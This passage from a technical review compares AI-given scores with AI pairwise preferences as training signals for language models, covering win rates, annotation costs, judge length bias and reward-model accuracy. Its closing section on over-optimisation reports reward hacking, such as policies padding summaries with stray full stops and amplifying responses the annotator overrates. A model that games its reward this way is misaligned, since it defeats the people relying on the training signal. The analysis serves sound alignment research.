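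DAR also has a second penalty, which discourages the policy from moving too far from its current version in a single step. When He and colleagues added this penalty to PPO in 2026, PPO's win rate on helpfulness rose from 80.9% to 88.4% with the same kind of scores. Qwen2-72B gave the scores and also judged the test. The idea works for choices too, as in *BPO* (2024), which keeps a preference-trained policy close to the model that wrote the latest responses and reports better results than other online preference methods.

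Tuning matters about as much. He et al. (2026) tuned the settings for the score-based methods but took those for DPO, IPO and SLiC from Guo et al. IPO's win rate on helpfulness rose from 79.7% in the 2025 paper to 88.2% in the 2026 paper, which lists a different penalty setting for IPO. PPO's win rate on the same task rose from 72.9% to 80.6% after changes to its set-up.

The 2026 results add GRPO, another algorithm that learns from scores. Averaged over the three tasks, PPO reaches 78.8%, RLOO 83.5% and GRPO 85.2%, while the three preference methods reach 83.1% to 84.6%. DAR reaches 92.4%. Most of its lead comes from summaries, where it is 15 points ahead of the next method. It leads by 1.7 points on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness.

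The newest training runs don't help to separate the effect of the form of judgement from that of the algorithm, because all the methods tested learned from scores. With Qwen3-32B as the annotator and GPT-5.1 as the judge, DAR beat the starting model on 80% of summaries, and RLOO did so on 69%.

### Judging the trained policies

GPT-4-Turbo judged all of these policies, with no human judges, using the same pairwise prompts that He and colleagues used to collect AI preferences. Their evidence that AI reward is better therefore depends on AI preference. They don't say whether GPT-4-Turbo saw each pair in both orders, which matters given how much order bias they found in other annotators.

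Response length could also have affected the results. DAR's summaries averaged 250 characters, compared with 207 for DPO with AI preference and 162 for RLOO. For helpfulness, DPO's responses averaged 654 characters and DAR's 362. A judge that favours length would have helped DAR on summaries, where its lead is very large, and DPO on helpfulness, where the lead is small. The pattern fits a length bias but doesn't prove one, and He and colleagues didn't adjust the win rates for length.

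The confusing harmlessness prompt doesn't seem to have misled GPT-4-Turbo. If it had misread the question 40% of the time, no policy could have won more than about 60% of comparisons, but most won around 85%.

The harmlessness task has a different problem. Responses became extremely short, averaging about 50 characters for DAR and 29 (roughly five words) for PPO, yet PPO still won 82% of the time. Many of them were probably refusals, though He and colleagues give no examples. Once a policy refuses nearly everything, better supervision can do little to improve it, so the task may not show a difference between scores and choices even if one exists.

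### Counting annotations

In 2025, He and colleagues claimed that score-based methods needed 3–5 times fewer annotations than preference methods. They took this as proof that AI reward is the more efficient and informative form of supervision. In 2026, they made the smaller claim that only DAR converged with half the annotations. They now attribute the saving mainly to how DAR trains the policy.

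Some of the saving may come from the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the policy. In the 2026 experiments, preference methods used half the learning rate of most score-based methods. With smaller updates, a policy would need more annotations to reach the same point, whether they were scores or preferences.

The saving also depends on what counts as an annotation, which neither paper defines. The preference methods went through the training prompts five times. DAR went through them once for summaries and twice for dialogues, but generated four responses to each prompt instead of two. The table shows the totals per prompt over the whole training schedule.

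| Count per prompt | DAR, summaries | DAR, dialogues | Preference methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the prompt is used | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Responses written | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Annotator calls | 4 | 8 | 5 |

DAR needs far fewer prompts than the preference methods, but it uses only a fifth fewer annotator calls on summaries and 60% more on dialogues. The preference methods would need ten calls if the annotator saw every pair in both orders. These totals cover full training schedules, and a policy may stop improving earlier, so they don't disprove the claim that DAR converges with half the annotations. But a developer who pays for each call could save little or even spend more.

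A researcher could instead count the choices that the scores imply. For *n* responses, there are up to

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

of them. This exaggerates the saving from scoring, because a developer rarely needs to compare every pair. Sorting four responses takes at most five choices. Tied scores also imply no choice. At the 35% tie rate that Wang and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B, four scores imply an average of about four choices instead of six.

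The implied choices aren't independent, either. If the annotator mistakenly gives a poor response a 9, that response can outrank all three others, and one error then produces three wrong choices. Separate comparisons would give the annotator three chances to notice the flaw.

The compute needed per call also varies. A pairwise prompt contains two responses but gives the instructions and the user's question only once, while two scoring prompts repeat both. Training also uses compute to write the responses and update the policy. He and colleagues timed training for the score-based methods, which took 12 to 14 minutes per batch on two GPUs, but they did not time it for the preference methods.

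### Whether agreement predicts the final policy

Lee and colleagues tested their hypothesis that better agreement produces a better policy. They labelled the same summaries with two pairwise prompts, then trained a policy on each set of labels. The labels matched human preferences on 76.1% of pairs for the first prompt and 78.0% for the second. People preferred summaries from the second policy 59% of the time, or 55% after the adjustment for length.

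So a gain of only 1.9 percentage points in agreement came with a noticeably better policy. But this is one pair of policies, and results vary between experiments. The policy trained on the better labels beat the starting model 67% of the time in this test, while a policy trained with what appears to be the same set-up beat it 71% of the time in the main experiment.

The order reversed for the reward models trained on these labels. The model trained on the lower-agreement labels matched held-out human choices on 77.9% of pairs, compared with 74.2% for the other. The higher-agreement labels led to the better policy, so a researcher who chose by the reward model's agreement would have picked the worse one.

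The comparison between human and AI labels counts just as much against reward model accuracy as a predictor of policy quality. The table shows how often reward models trained on each kind of label matched held-out human choices, and the result of training a policy with those reward models.

| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, AI labels | How people judged the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | Equally good |
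| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | About equally good |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | AI labels better, with 88% of responses harmless against 76% |

The human-trained reward models had an advantage in the accuracy test because their training labels came from the same source as the test labels. They could gain accuracy by learning those annotators' habits, which may not matter to the people who later judge the policy.

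*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) noted that a good policy often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) measured where extra accuracy stops helping. It trained policies with PPO, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model and using reward models with a wide range of scores on the benchmark. Among the weakest reward models, a higher benchmark score roughly predicted a better policy. Above that level, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality.

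If AI annotators follow the same pattern, a lead in agreement should matter more for a weak annotator than for a strong one. Benchmark scores and agreement rates are on different scales, so the *RewardBench 2* figures don't show the agreement rate above which further increases stop helping.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used a better design in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They calculated 12 measures of reward model quality, using human preferences and questions with checkable answers, then trained policies with the reward models and let people vote on the results on a public platform. The same design could compare AI reward with AI preference without an AI judge to decide which policy was better.

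The experiments by He and colleagues allow a rough direct comparison of scores and choices. For each task, the table shows how much higher agreement was for scores than for choices with Qwen2-72B as the annotator. It also shows how far RLOO's win rate was above the average of the three online preference methods in each version of the study.

| Task | Lead in agreement | Lead in win rate, 2025 | Lead in win rate, 2026 |
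|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3.6 points | 2.5 points | −0.1 points |
| Helpfulness | 2.1 points | 1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| Harmlessness | 6.7 points | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |

In the 2025 figures, the task where scores have the largest lead in agreement is also where they have the smallest lead in win rate. In the 2026 figures, the tasks rank in the same order on both measures, but scores have the higher win rate on only one task. The agreement rates didn't change between the versions. Three tasks are too few to establish a relationship between agreement and win rate, and changing how the methods were set up reversed the apparent one.

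### Why an accurate annotator can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy and training results can diverge. It proves that a policy takes a long time to reach a given improvement in true quality if the reward varies little across the responses the policy tends to write. This holds even if the reward ranks those responses correctly, which is all that agreement measures.

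A small example shows the effect. Suppose a policy gives a good, a fair or a poor answer to a prompt, each with a probability of one third. Their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0. Two annotators score them:

| | Good | Fair | Poor | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 0.0003 |
| Annotator B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2 of 3 | 0.096 |

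In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the policy has an adjustable number for each answer, and a higher number makes the answer more probable. One update changes the number for answer *i* by

$$\Delta_i = \eta \, \pi_i \, (r_i - \bar{r})$$

where η is the learning rate, $\pi_i$ the answer's current probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar{r}$ the average score. With a learning rate of 1, one update raises the average true quality from 0.5 to 0.502 with annotator A and to 0.535 with annotator B. B makes a mistake that A doesn't, but improves the policy about 16 times as fast because it clearly separates the good answer from the rest.

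Multiplying A's scores by 20 would solve the problem here, and dividing by the standard deviation, as DAR does, has a similar effect. Rescaling can't help with ties. If all four responses to a prompt get a 7, the variance is zero on any scale, and the scores can't train the policy to favour one response over another. Tied whole-number scores are therefore a problem for training with AI reward as well as for calculating agreement.

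A forced choice between two responses gives the policy something to learn from even when their scores would tie. If choices on such pairs are right 60% of the time, 100 pairs produce 60 updates in the right direction and 40 in the wrong one, so the policy improves slowly on average. An averaged score can have the same effect.

High variance in an annotator's scores is useful only when it reflects differences in response quality. Random scores would also vary widely, but the policy would learn nothing from them. Agreement and variance therefore have to be considered together.

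The best annotator can also depend on the starting policy, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves for reward models. For example, an annotator that distinguishes well between poor and fair answers but gives every competent answer a 9 would be useful for training a weak policy and almost useless for a strong one. It could also become less useful during training, as the policy starts to write mostly competent answers. A single agreement rate on a fixed dataset can't reveal either effect.

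### Over-optimisation

Training makes highly scored responses more common, so the policy can shift towards responses that were rare in the dataset used to measure agreement. If the annotator overrates some of these responses, the reward can keep rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

The experiments above include small examples of this. Lee and colleagues' trained policies often added extra full stops or spaces to the end of summaries, possibly because the reward model had learned to score them higher. The researchers removed these symbols before showing the summaries to people. When He and colleagues removed the part of DAR's penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model, the policy wrote needlessly long responses, and 8% of them did not end properly.

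The penalty limits over-optimisation, but how well it does so depends on the size of the annotator's errors. Let β be the strength of the penalty and $\pi_0$ the starting model. The policy with the best balance between reward and penalty gives each response a probability of

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses have a flaw that the annotator overrates, and all the others get the same score. Scores from 1 to 10 are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, as in direct-RLAIF, and β is 0.05. If the annotator scores flawed responses half a point higher than the others, they make up 9% of the best policy's output. With a gap of one point they make up 46%, and with a gap of two points, 99%.

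Agreement would be the same in all three cases, because the flawed response wins every comparison with a sound one. Agreement depends only on how many pairs the annotator gets wrong, while training on scores also depends on the size of each error. So although score margins make AI reward more informative, they can also make its mistakes more damaging.

Training on pairwise preferences can also lead to over-optimisation. If the annotator always prefers the flawed response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy makes that response more probable, and there is no margin at which it stops falling. In the 2025 experiments, He and colleagues blamed over-optimisation for the long helpfulness responses of the preference-trained policies. They also blamed it for long summaries, but those came from policies trained to imitate the highest-scoring responses.

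Using the AI annotator's judgements directly prevents a reward model from going stale, but it doesn't remove the annotator's blind spots. Developers can look for these by taking pairs of responses from the policy at several stages of training, having people label them, and measuring how often the annotator's scores and choices agree with the human labels at each stage. With 500 pairs per stage, the standard error of each agreement rate would be about 2 percentage points. If people still agree with one another but the annotator increasingly disagrees with them, the policy has probably found something that the annotator overrates. Agreement may also fall because the policy's responses have become more alike, in which case people will agree less with one another too.
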